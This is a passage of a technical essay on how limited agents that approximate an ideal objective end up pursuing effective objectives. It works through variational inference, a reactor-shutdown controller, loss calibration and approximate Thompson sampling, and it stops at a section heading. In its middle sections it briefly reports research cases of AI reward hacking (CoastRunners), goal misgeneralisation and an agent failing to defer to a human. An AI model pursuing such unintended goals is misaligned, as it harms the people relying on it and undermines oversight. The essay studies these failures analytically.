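# What Goals Limited Agents Pursue When They Approximate an Ideal Objective

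## Ideal objectives, limited agents and what counts as a graceful failure

Decision theory describes an ideal agent that always picks the best action open to it given its evidence. People, animals and computer programs can do this only in very small problems, because finding the best action in larger ones takes more computation than they have. Instead, they approximate by simplifying their beliefs, planning only a few steps ahead, or guessing roughly how good an outcome would be. A given shortcut tends to go wrong in the same way each time, so an agent that uses it can look much like an agent that wants something else. Work in statistics, psychology and artificial intelligence bears on what such an agent in effect pursues and how much it loses by doing so.

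### The ideal, and why real agents miss it

The standard account of ideal choice is expected utility theory. It gives every possible outcome x a number u(x), the outcome's utility, and scores each action a by the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) · u(x)

The *ideal objective* is what an agent is meant to maximise, in the form that an agent with unlimited computation would maximise. A *limited agent* is one whose inference or planning falls short of what that objective requires. The ideal agent takes the action with the highest score, meaning the highest expected utility. If utility is money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 scores +5, and the same gamble with a two-thirds chance of losing scores 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic justification, which is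 that anyone whose preferences satisfy three consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function u.

Agents with limited time and memory easily fall short of the ideal. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of being offered £100 to find the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. An ideal agent would collect the money, because the answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic the reader already accepts. The same chapter calculates that to hold probabilities over just 50 independent yes-or-no propositions, a robot would need to store about 1.1 quadrillion numbers, one for each combination. Planning is no easier, since a week with 300 two-way decisions allows roughly 10^90 plans, according to a count by the philosopher John Pollock reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*.

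In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with a kind of rationality that real organisms could manage with their limited information and computing power. He soon called it *bounded rationality*. His best-known rule is satisficing, by which someone rents the first apartment that passes a preset threshold instead of comparing them all. Critics reply that setting the threshold well may be as hard as optimising. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good suggested maximising expected utility while accounting for the resources used in deliberation, but choosing the best deliberation can be harder than the original decision. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed optimising an agent's program instead of its individual actions. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program its machine can run would do better, on average,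 in the environments it faces. No program on a personal computer plays perfect tournament chess, since a full search would overrun the clock. But only finitely many programs fit in eight megabytes of memory, so at least one of them has the best expected score. Psychologists have a related idea called resource rationality, which treats many human biases as worthwhile ways to save mental effort. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's view to AI agents that must decide how much computation, money and human attention to use on a decision.

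Some program can always meet the standard of bounded optimality. But the best program for a small machine may still do far worse than the ideal, and may err consistently in one direction, so the standard leaves the present question open. The older philosophical view keeps the ideal as the standard and ranks real agents by how closely they approximate it. One difficulty with this view is that a unique ideal may not exist. It also tends to assume that an agent whose method is nearly ideal will get nearly ideal results, which is true in some cases and badly false in others.

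### Where the error enters

An error can enter through the agent's beliefs. After new evidence, an agent should hold the *posterior*, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each state of the world by the probability of the evidence in that state, then divides by the sum of these products over every possible state. For large problems nobody can compute that sum, so the agent uses an *approximate posterior*, a simpler distribution that it can compute. False beliefs can make a harmless goal dangerous. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose only goal is to deliver a pizza, but whose map mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic.

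Errors can also enter through the *planner*, the procedure that turns an objective and beliefs into actions. Planners often simplify the problem by ignoring everything beyond the next few steps. A drone that plans this way can fly into a dead end even with a perfect map and the right goal. Finally, the agent may misjudge how good an outcome is. For example, a chess program that stops its search after ten moves has to estimate the value of the position it has reached.

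Errors of belief need a measure, and the usual one is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For distributions r and s over the same states,

KL(r‖s) = Σ r(z) · ln( r(z) / s(z) )

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.99 that the drone's landing spot is clear and 0.01 that somebody is standing on it. Call this posterior p. The drone's simplified belief q puts the same probabilities at 0.9999 and 0.0001. Then:

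KL(p‖q) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9999) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.0001) ≈ −0.00985 + 0.04605 = 0.0362

KL(q‖p) = 0.9999 ln(0.9999/0.99) + 0.0001 ln(0.0001/0.01) ≈ 0.00995 − 0.00046 = 0.0095

The first figure is nearly four times the second. If the drone rounds the small probability down to zero, the first becomes infinite, while the second rises only to about 0.01. The first order averages over what the evidence supports, so it penalises a belief that dismisses a real possibility. Such a possibility hardly counts in the second order, which averages over what the agent believes. Variational inference, a widely used method for approximating a posterior, minimises the second. Levine explains that it can do so without computing the sum over all states, which is why it needs relatively little computation.

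### What the agent in effect pursues

The *effective objective* of a limited agent is an objective for which its actual behaviour would be optimal or close to it. The nearest earlier term is the "behavioral objective" of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), meaning what an optimiser appears to be optimising for. Any behaviour is optimal for some objective, so an effective objective is informative only if an observer can state it briefly and use it to predict choices not yet seen. Which effective objective an observer infers also depends on what they take the agent to believe. The pizza drone's behaviour, for example, could be explained by either a bad map or a bad goal.

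Two other failures look similar. The designers may have written down the wrong objective. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly collecting checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race, because its reward favoured this. Or the objective may be right but training may still instil a different goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies the term only when the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal. The standard example is a game-playing agent that learned to open boxes with keys and then, in a new setting, kept competently collecting keys after most of them had stopped being useful.

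Extra computation should eventually shrink a pure approximation error. It does not correct a misspecified objective, and it makes the agent better at exploiting one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that when an agent has learned the wrong goal, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards that goal.

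Failures in real systems cannot always be classified as either a stable unintended goal or random error. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent on simple navigation tasks. The agent succeeded every time it needed a key to get through a door, but it also picked up the key in 17% of runs where the key was useless. The paper conjectures that the model had absorbed an association between keys and progress in games, which the instructions did not fully suppress. An agent with a steady desire for keys would presumably pick them up more often, but random errors would not favour keys in particular.

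### Deviation is certain, but its size is not

One might hope that training simply delivers the objective it targets. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this belief the *objective satisfaction assumption* and argue that it fails in every realistic case. They compare the trained model with the best conceivable one and split the shortfall into three parts:

- Approximation error: no model of the chosen type and size can represent the best function exactly. (This is narrower than the usual sense of "approximation error", which covers any shortfall from the ideal.)
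- Estimation error: the training data are a finite and imperfect sample of the situations the model will meet.
- Optimisation error: training stops before it finds the best model for those data.

None of these disappears with real data and finite computers, so the trained model almost surely deviates from its objective, however well the designers specified it. This conclusion seems right, but Maier and colleagues go too far in treating each of the three parts as zero or greater. Optimisation error can be negative when measured on real situations. Engineers often stop training early because the half-trained model does better on new data than the exact minimiser of the training loss would. The errors can therefore partly cancel, but their total is never negative, because no model can do better than the best conceivable one.

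The argument doesn't establish how large the deviation is or which way it points. A model that misclassifies one image in a billion violates the assumption, as does one that misclassifies half of them. We also can't tell from a shortfall in score whether the model's mistakes are scattered or all lean the same way. To conclude that the deviation leads to serious harm, Maier and colleagues need a further premise about how the gap between the measured objective and the intended one behaves under heavy optimisation, and they concede that nobody can check this premise in advance.

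### Measuring partial competence

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a precise way to say that an agent is good but imperfect. Their agents receive goals made of sub-goals, such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in that state at the next step", chained in sequence or offered as alternatives. The number of sub-goals in the longest chain is the goal's depth. A *bounded agent* has a failure rate δ between 0 and 1 and a maximum goal depth n, and for every goal of depth n or less it satisfies

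P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time, by either route.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, works through a smaller case. An agent stands in the middle of a row of five positions, and its goal is to reach either end and jump straight back to the middle on the next step. Always moving left succeeds with probability p_L and always moving right with probability p_R, depending on how reliable each move is. If p_L is 0.80 and p_R is 0.85, an agent that wrongly goes left achieves 94% of the best possible success rate, so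 δ is about 0.06 for this goal. Because the two probabilities are close, the mistake is easy to make and lowers the success rate only slightly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) allows for such mistakes in its definition of a bounded AI, which reliably rejects an option only when another is better by more than some margin λ. If all its mistakes are of that kind, no single choice falls short of the best option by more than λ.

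The definition by δ and n also constrains beliefs. Richens and colleagues prove that, if such an agent does not randomise, the probability P of each transition in its environment can be estimated from its behaviour to within √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). An agent competent at long goals must therefore have learned a good deal about how its world works, though it may still be wrong about rare events. With δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the bound for an event with a true probability of 0.01 is about 0.02, so the agent could behave as though the event could never happen.

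A guarantee over every goal is also hard to meet. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth they tested, each agent failed completely (δ = 1) on some goals, even when its average shortfall was small, so they had to use averages instead. In a variant of the definition, they measure δ against the agent's own model of the world instead of the real one, which separates bad planning from bad beliefs. Neither version accounts for stakes, so an agent can have a δ of 0.01 whether failure means a cold meal or an injured pedestrian.

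### Graceful and arbitrary failure

*Value loss* is how much worse an agent does, by the ideal objective, than an ideal agent would in its place. A failure is *graceful* if the value loss shrinks smoothly to zero as the approximation error shrinks. It is *arbitrary in size* if an approximation error, however small, can cause a loss of any size. Whether a failure counts as graceful or arbitrary in size can depend on how one measures the error, as the two KL figures for the drone suggest. A failure is *arbitrary in direction* if the agent's behaviour serves no stable objective.

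We can therefore ask of any limited agent whether it behaves as if it were pursuing some other objective that we can name, and whether a small error causes only a small loss.

The answers are independent. For example, suppose a program must choose repeatedly between two delivery routes, A and B. A is worth 10 by the ideal objective, and B is worth less. One version of the program always takes B because B is faster. Another takes whichever route it considers first, which is A half the time. The table gives the average loss per choice.

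| | B is worth 9.9 | B is worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the faster route, B | 0.1 | 1,010 |
| Takes whichever route comes up first | 0.05 | 505 |

The first program's effective objective is clearly speed. The second has no meaningful effective objective, because total indifference between the routes would fit its choices but would fit any other choices equally well. Both programs lose almost nothing in the left-hand column, and both are disastrous in the right-hand column. Knowing what an agent pursues is therefore not enough to determine how much it loses, because the loss also depends on the stakes.

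Even when two programs' losses are equal, it matters whether their errors lean in a consistent direction. An operator who knows that a program favours speed can predict where it will go wrong and block route B, but can't anticipate the erratic program's errors in the same way. However, a consistent error can also do more harm if the agent is competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that an agent that capably pursues a wrongly learned goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, which an incompetent agent is less likely to reach.

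## Deciding from an approximate belief: the reactor example

The simplest case is an agent that has the right objective and plans perfectly but holds an approximate posterior. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) illustrates this with a nuclear reactor controller that must decide from noisy measurements whether to shut the reactor down. The controller's belief can be close to the exact posterior by the usual measure and still lead to the wrong decision.

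### Fitting a simple belief to a complicated one

Suppose the reactor's core melts above 365 degrees, and the readings fit two explanations. There is a 95% probability that the reactor is running normally at about 300 degrees and a 5% probability that it is at about 400. Under each explanation, the temperature follows a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The posterior p therefore has a tall peak and a low one, and it is simple enough to check an approximation against.

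Variational inference first fixes a family of distributions that are easy to compute with, such as all single Gaussians. It then searches the family for the member q with the smallest KL(q‖p). The search can do without the sum in Bayes' rule, as Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, explain. Written out, the divergence is

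KL(q‖p) = Σ q(z) · ln( q(z) / (prior(z) × likelihood(z)) ) + ln(probability of the evidence)

The last term contains that sum but is the same for every q, so the search can ignore it. The first term is an average over q, so a program can estimate it by drawing samples from q. The program adjusts the mean and spread of q until the first term stops falling.

Averaging over q also causes the method to drop peaks. The table compares a narrow Gaussian that covers only the tall peak with a wide one that has the same mean and variance as p.

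| Approximation q | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) | Probability of meltdown under q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: mean 300, standard deviation 10 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 4 in 100 billion |
| Wide: mean 305, standard deviation 24 | 1.47 | 0.68 | 0.6% |

Where the narrow Gaussian has non-negligible probability, its density is 1/0.95 times that of p, so its KL(q‖p) is ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. The wide Gaussian puts much of its probability on temperatures that are very unlikely under p, where the ratio q/p is huge. Variational inference therefore picks the narrow one. Minimising KL(p‖q) instead would favour the wide one.

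Theory has begun to explain this well-known effect. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, study the popular version of the method that treats all unknown quantities as independent. They derive explicit bounds on how much probability the best fit gives to each component of a posterior whose components are well separated. A richer family doesn't necessarily help, since Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, show that the search can lose peaks the family can represent. One remedy is annealing, which flattens the posterior early in the search and gradually sharpens it. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) shows that a suitable schedule prevents the loss in a simple class of Gaussian mixtures. The problem arises only when the peaks are far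 enough apart. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) found that when they are close together, the best single Gaussian straddles them.

Reversing the order of the divergence does not always help. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) tried both orders on regression with small neural networks, whose posteriors have many peaks. In one comparison, the average prediction error was 31.4 with KL(p‖q) and 0.4 with KL(q‖p). A likely reason is that KL(p‖q) favors a distribution wide enough to cover every peak, and such a distribution puts most of its weight between the peaks, on networks that fit the data badly.

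### What the controller loses

Let shutting down cost 1 and a missed meltdown cost C. Leaving the reactor on then costs 0.05C on average, so an ideal agent shuts it down whenever C is above 20. The controller with the narrow belief leaves it on, unless C exceeds about 25 billion. Its value loss is

0.05C − 1

This loss is 4 when C is 100 and 499 when C is 10,000. The KL error is 0.05 in both cases because the fitting does not use C. With the wide belief, the controller also leaves the reactor on when C is 100, but shuts it down once C passes 162, so its loss never exceeds about 7.

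What is the controller with the narrow belief in effect pursuing? It scores each action a by Σ q(z)·u(z, a), which equals

Σ p(z) · [ q(z)/p(z) · u(z, a) ]

The controller therefore behaves like an agent that has the exact posterior but whose utilities are multiplied by q(z)/p(z). This factor is about 1.05 for normal running and nearly zero for a meltdown, so the controller acts as if meltdowns barely mattered.

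Almost any approximate belief allows a description like this, so the description should be tested by whether it predicts what the controller will do after new readings. As evidence of overheating accumulates, the best narrow fit stays on the normal peak until the hot peak becomes more probable, then jumps to the hot peak. The controller thus shuts down only when a meltdown is more likely than not. An exact agent would follow the same rule if C, the loss from a missed meltdown, were 2, because twice the probability of a meltdown exceeds 1, the loss from a shutdown, only when that probability exceeds one half. Over many situations, then, the controller has a stable effective objective in which a missed meltdown is twice as bad as a shutdown, whatever C really is. An observer who assumed that the controller's beliefs were exact would conclude that its designers had set C to 2.

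This depends on the search finding the best fit. A search that starts near the hot peak can get stuck there, even though that fit has a KL error of 3.0. The controller would then shut down a reactor that is probably running normally. If the starting point varies between occasions, the controller's choices don't follow any stable objective.

A belief that drops possibilities can also remove an agent's reason to ask for help. The extreme case is a belief that keeps only a single best guess. Engineers ordinarily train neural networks this way, as *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) explains. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) simulated a machine that had to infer a human's utility from past choices and could defer to the human. In 1,000 simulations, the machine never calculated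 that deferring was optimal when it kept only a best guess. Three approximations that kept some uncertainty led to decisions similar to one another, which suggests that even a crude estimate of uncertainty can be useful.

### Why exact beliefs can ignore the decision

An agent that can compute the exact posterior p can separate inference from decision. It computes p without considering how the probabilities will be used, then uses them to score its actions. If C rises from 100 to 10,000, the agent only has to redo the scoring, because p already contains every probability needed for any utility function.

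An approximation loses some of this information, and whether the loss matters depends on the decision. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, conclude that separating the two steps is no longer optimal with approximate posteriors. The narrow Gaussian is good enough for estimating the reactor's most likely temperature, and for the shutdown decision if C is 10, because an agent using it would leave the reactor on, as the ideal agent would.

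Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, gives an example in which the approximation with the lower KL error is worse for one of two decisions. The posterior covers four quantities, with a correlation of 0.70 between the first two and 0.35 between the last two. One approximation keeps only the stronger correlation and has a KL error of 0.07, while another keeps only the weaker and has an error of 0.62. If the decision depends on the last two quantities, keeping the stronger correlation leads to a loss of 0.12 and keeping the weaker leads to none. If it depends on the first two, keeping the stronger leads to no loss and keeping the weaker leads to a loss of 0.49. *Decision-Aware Approximation of Belief Functions for Evidential Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a route-finding problem, where the closest approximation to the evidence changes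 the chosen route.

A belief can mislead even if every individual probability in it is right. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions*, study systems that predict items separately and then act on the whole group. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps on one power supply, which has a 5% chance of failing and stopping both. Each pump has a 5% chance of stopping, but a controller that treats them as independent puts the chance of losing both at 0.25% instead of 5%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the shared uncertainty for selected groups of films in a test on film recommendations, average utility rose by 0.006 to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is small, but a bad film recommendation does far less harm than a meltdown.

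Lacoste-Julien and colleagues point out that KL(p‖q) is the value an agent loses by reporting q when its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. There is no general reason for a controller with a different task to minimise it.

### Fitting the belief to the decision

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues proposed *loss-calibrated inference*, which takes the decision into account while fitting the belief. Ideally, the agent would choose a q that leads to the action with the lowest expected loss under p. In the reactor example, infinitely many beliefs do this, since any q that gives a meltdown a probability above 1/C leads to a shutdown. But checking this directly requires p, which the agent cannot compute.

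Their practical method instead fits q to a *utility-weighted posterior*. It first turns costs into positive utilities U by subtracting them from a large constant. For a given action a, it then gives each state the weight

p(z) · U(a, z)

and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The algorithm alternates between two steps: it fits q to the weighted posterior for the current action, and then picks the best action according to the new q.

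They tested this on 100 artificial classification problems, each with 15 training examples, and varied the relative penalties for false alarms and misses. They scored each method from 0, for the ideal decisions, to 1, for always doing the opposite. The baseline was the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the posterior's highest point. When the penalty for a false alarm was 0.19 times the penalty for a miss, calibration reduced the baseline's score from 0.0099 to 0.0084. When it was 0.05 times, calibration reduced the score only from 0.1891 to 0.1890. Uncalibrated *expectation propagation* scored 0.0011 and 0.0033 in these two cases, much better than the baseline with or without calibration.

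Expectation propagation replaces each piece of evidence's contribution with a simple factor, such as a Gaussian. It removes one factor at a time, puts the true contribution in its place, and chooses a new factor so that the approximation matches the mean and variance of the result. Repeating this for all the evidence approximately minimises KL(p‖q), the order that penalises missing peaks, but the process is not guaranteed to converge.

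*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) combines loss calibration with expectation propagation by adding a factor for utility. In the paper's version of the reactor problem, variational inference, expectation propagation and loss-calibrated variational inference all leave the reactor on when the ideal decision is to shut it down, while the paper's own method shuts it down.

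It may seem odd that a method designed for the decision should still get it wrong. The method maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of expected utility, which Kuśmierczyk and colleagues write in two parts:

ln( expected utility of a ) ≥ Σ q(z) · ln U(a, z) − KL(q‖p)

With C at 100, subtracting each loss from 100 makes leaving the reactor on worth 100 if it is running normally and 0 if it melts, while shutting it down is worth 99 either way. With the narrow belief, the bound is 4.554 for leaving it on and 4.544 for shutting it down, so the method leaves it on. The true values are 4.554 and 4.595, so shutting it down is the better choice. The bound for shutting it down is too low because no single Gaussian can closely match both peaks. The weighting can also worsen the error in a way that looks a lot like wishful thinking. If the current action is to leave the reactor on, the weighting gives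 meltdown states no weight, and the new belief then supports leaving it on.

Morais and Pillow's method avoids this in their example because a shutdown has full utility if a meltdown was coming and less if the reactor was sound. Weighting by the utility of a shutdown therefore enlarges the hot peak, and matching the mean and variance stretches the Gaussian towards it. The resulting belief exaggerates the danger, as people may when extreme outcomes come to mind too easily. It would be a poor guide to the reactor's average temperature, for example.

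Their broader tests are less encouraging. On artificial classification problems like those of 2011, variational inference lost between 5% and 15% of the range from best to worst decisions, and expectation propagation lost less than 0.2%. Calibration made no statistically significant difference for either method. However, the posteriors in these problems have only one peak, so we can learn little from them about the failure in the reactor.

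Calibration also has practical drawbacks. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change an ideal agent's decisions, but Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show that it weakens the calibration, whose effect disappears as the constant grows. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, object that the agent must repeat the computationally intensive fitting whenever its utilities change. They also find it unappealing in principle to revise a belief when only the stakes have changed. Their alternative leaves the belief alone and trains a separate network to correct its predictions for each decision task. In their experiments, this method matched or outperformed the competing ones. But it starts from the approximate predictions, so it can do little if they already exclude the meltdown.

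### How much a small error can cost

For utilities between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that the value loss is at most twice the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. If costs range from 0 to C, the limit becomes

value loss ≤ 2C × total variation distance

For the narrow belief the distance is 0.05, so the limit is 10 when C is 100 and 1,000 when C is 10,000. The actual losses, 4 and 499, are about half these limits. A standard inequality gives a looser limit, C·√(2·KL), where KL is the KL divergence between the two beliefs, taken in either order. *Probabilistic Output-Space Multimodal Alignment for Biological Foundation Models* (2026) uses a limit of this form to choose among candidate experiments.

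If the stakes have a fixed ceiling, the limit on the loss therefore falls smoothly to zero as the KL error does. Without a ceiling, the loss can be arbitrarily large even when the KL error is tiny. A controller that overlooks a one-in-a-million meltdown has a KL error of about 0.000001, yet it loses 999 on average if the meltdown does a billion in damage. Even with a ceiling, the guarantee can be too weak to use. When C is 10,000, the KL error must be under five billionths to guarantee a loss below 1.

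*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar limit for an agent that acts over many steps. This limit is higher for long-term plans because it scales with the most the agent could lose over the whole plan. If the agent discounts each step by 1%, that maximum loss is 100 times the range of rewards in a single step. The approximation error can also grow if the agent keeps learning from its own approximate beliefs.

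Some common loss functions have no upper limit. If an agent's loss is the square of its error in estimating a quantity, using q instead of p adds the squared difference between their means to its expected loss. Huggins and colleagues construct single-peaked distributions whose means differ by arbitrarily many of p's standard deviations, even though KL(q‖p) stays below 0.9. They note that in practice the divergence can easily range from 1 to nearly 500. The Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far probability would have to move to turn q into p, does limit the error in the mean. But it limits the error in expected loss only when the loss changes gradually with the state, which is not true of the reactor, where the loss from a meltdown jumps at 365 degrees.

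For a choice between two actions, Plummer's approach gives a more useful figure, the smallest KL error that can change the decision. In the reactor this is 0.025 when C is 100 and 0.051 when C is 10,000, just below the narrow belief's error of 0.0513. At higher stakes, it takes a somewhat larger error to cause the wrong decision, but the resulting loss is far greater. More evidence usually helps. Nguyen, Westerhout and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of variational approximations under bounded Kullback–Leibler divergence*, prove that if the exact posterior settles on the truth as data accumulate, so does any approximation whose KL error stays bounded. This result is of little use when a controller has to act before more data arrive.

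*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) draws samples from a variational belief and reweights them to correct its bias. In practice this would not repair the controller's belief, because the narrow Gaussian would produce a temperature above 365 only about once in 25 billion draws, leaving no such samples to reweight. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) uses past results to measure the gap between the utility a decision-maker expects and the utility it obtains. The controller expects no loss from leaving the reactor on, so this gap would reveal its mistake only after meltdowns had occurred.

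A more promising remedy is to trust the belief less as the stakes rise. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, judge each action by the worst distribution within a set KL distance of the approximate one. With the narrow belief, a distance of 0.18 is enough to make the controller shut down when C is 100, and 0.0014 is enough when C is 10,000. The distance is hard to choose. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) warns that around a very concentrated belief, a fixed distance allows so little variation that a decision can look robust when it isn't. And if an approximation gives meltdowns a probability of exactly zero, so does every distribution within any finite distance of it.

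## Errors that grow over time: a learning agent and a self-modifying one

The reactor controller made a single decision, but when an agent acts repeatedly, its choice at one step can change what it knows at the next, or even which program it runs. A small error may then be corrected, cause the same loss at every step, or grow. Two sets of theorems show that the outcome depends on the kind of error. One set concerns an agent that learns from its own choices, and the other concerns an agent that can rewrite itself.

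### Learning from one's own choices

In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several *arms*. Each arm pays random rewards around a fixed average that the agent does not know, and the agent sees only what its chosen arm pays. It therefore has to divide its choices between the arm that looks best and arms it knows less about. Its *regret* after T steps is its expected shortfall compared with always choosing the best arm:

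Regret(T) = T · m* − E[ m(A₁) + … + m(A_T) ]

Here m* is the best arm's average reward, and m(A_t) is the average reward of the arm chosen at step t. Every learner has some regret because it must try the arms to compare them. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks to zero. If it grows linearly, the agent keeps losing at the same average rate however long it learns.

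*Thompson sampling* is a popular method for such problems. At each step the agent draws a set of averages from its posterior, chooses the arm that is best in that draw, and updates the posterior on the reward. It thus chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best. The agent explores less as the posterior narrows. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) reports a formula for typical regret. For two arms that pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula implies a regret of about 11 after a million steps, compared with 100,000 for always choosing the worse arm.

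*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) uses these two arms to show what happens when the agent draws from an approximate posterior. The agent starts with a misleading prior, which puts the averages at 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. One version of the agent draws from the exact posterior p. The others draw from a distribution q with the same centre as p but either 4.5 or 0.3 times its width. KL(p‖q) is 2 for the wide q, and KL(q‖p) is 1.5 for the narrow one.

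The table shows how likely each version is to choose arm 1, the better arm, if it has not tried that arm before.

| | Exact | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first step | 13% | 40% | 0.008% |
| After learning arm 2's average | 21% | 43% | 0.4% |

Phan and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times for 100 steps. Both approximations had more regret on average than the exact version, for different reasons. The wide agent's posterior mostly concentrated on arm 1, like the exact agent's, but it still chose arm 2 too often. The narrow agent chose arm 2 most of the time, and its posterior never concentrated on either arm.

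The narrow agent's mistake would be easy to correct. A single typical reward of 0.6 from arm 1 would raise its estimate of that arm from 0.1 to 0.53, which is above arm 2's true average. But because its estimate is so low, the agent tries arm 1 only about once in 260 steps (a 0.4% chance per step) and rarely gets the data it needs.

To check this explanation, Phan and colleagues had one agent gather data and scored the choices another agent would make from it. The narrow agent did much better with the exact agent's data than with its own. The exact agent did about as badly as the narrow one when both used the narrow agent's data. The wide agent scored about the same whichever agent had gathered the data.

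### Why learning may not correct the error

A run of 100 steps is too short to show whether regret grows linearly in the long term. Phan and colleagues prove that linear growth is possible even if the approximation error stays below a small limit ε at every step. They measure this error with the *α-divergences*, a family that includes both orders of the KL divergence. The two orders allow different failures.

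Their first theorem covers KL(p‖q). It constructs q by dividing the probability of every state in which arm 1 is better by a constant r, slightly above 1, and moving what is left over to the states in which arm 2 is better. The error never exceeds ln r. Yet however strongly the evidence favours arm 1, the agent still chooses arm 2 with a probability of at least 1 − 1/r. If ln r = ε, this makes the regret in the example at least

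0.1 · (1 − e^(−ε)) per step

With ε at 0.01, the loss is about 0.001 per step, or 995 after a million steps, roughly 90 times the regret of exact Thompson sampling. More data cannot help, because p is already right and the error enters afterwards. The loss per step shrinks smoothly to zero with ε, so by that measure the failure is graceful, but the total loss over an unlimited run is infinite for any ε above zero.

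The second theorem covers KL(q‖p), the order that variational inference minimises. Here q leaves out every state in which arm 1 is better. If p gives probability z to arm 2 being better, the error is ln(1/z). The narrow belief in the reactor example had the same kind of error, but new readings could eventually have corrected it. The bandit agent sees rewards only from the arm it chooses, and the theorem assumes a prior under which arm 2's rewards give no information about the difference between the arms. As a result, z never changes, and the agent chooses arm 2 forever, losing 0.1 at every step.

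For a small error to do this, the prior must already favour the wrong arm. An error of 0.05 requires z to be about 0.95. Phan and colleagues suspect that for any z, a small enough error would let regret grow more slowly than T, but they have not proved it. The special prior isn't essential, though. In their own example, where the agent's initial beliefs about the two arms are independent, an approximation that ignored arm 1 altogether would start with an error of about 0.14 and settle at about 0.24.

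Their third theorem remedies this second failure with *forced exploration*. At step t, the agent chooses an arm at random with a small probability, such as 1/t, and otherwise uses the approximation. The probability falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every arm. Over a million steps, it makes only about 14 random choices, which reduce its total reward by about 0.7 in the example.

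These few choices guarantee that the exact posterior p eventually settles on the best arm, and the approximation q must then do the same. A wrong arm with probability p₂ under p and q₂ under q contributes q₂ · ln(q₂/p₂) to the error, which grows without limit as p₂ approaches zero unless q₂ approaches zero too. This holds however large the error limit is, but the theorem doesn't bound how long it takes. With a limit of 2, for instance, the agent may still choose the wrong arm 18% of the time when that arm's probability of being the best under p is one in a million.

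In simulations, forced exploration reduced the narrow agent's regret but didn't help the wide agent, which already had good data. In a problem with 50 arms and 3,000 steps, forced exploration also helped both variational inference and *ensemble sampling*, which keeps a handful of models and picks one at random at each step.

### Limiting the error in both directions

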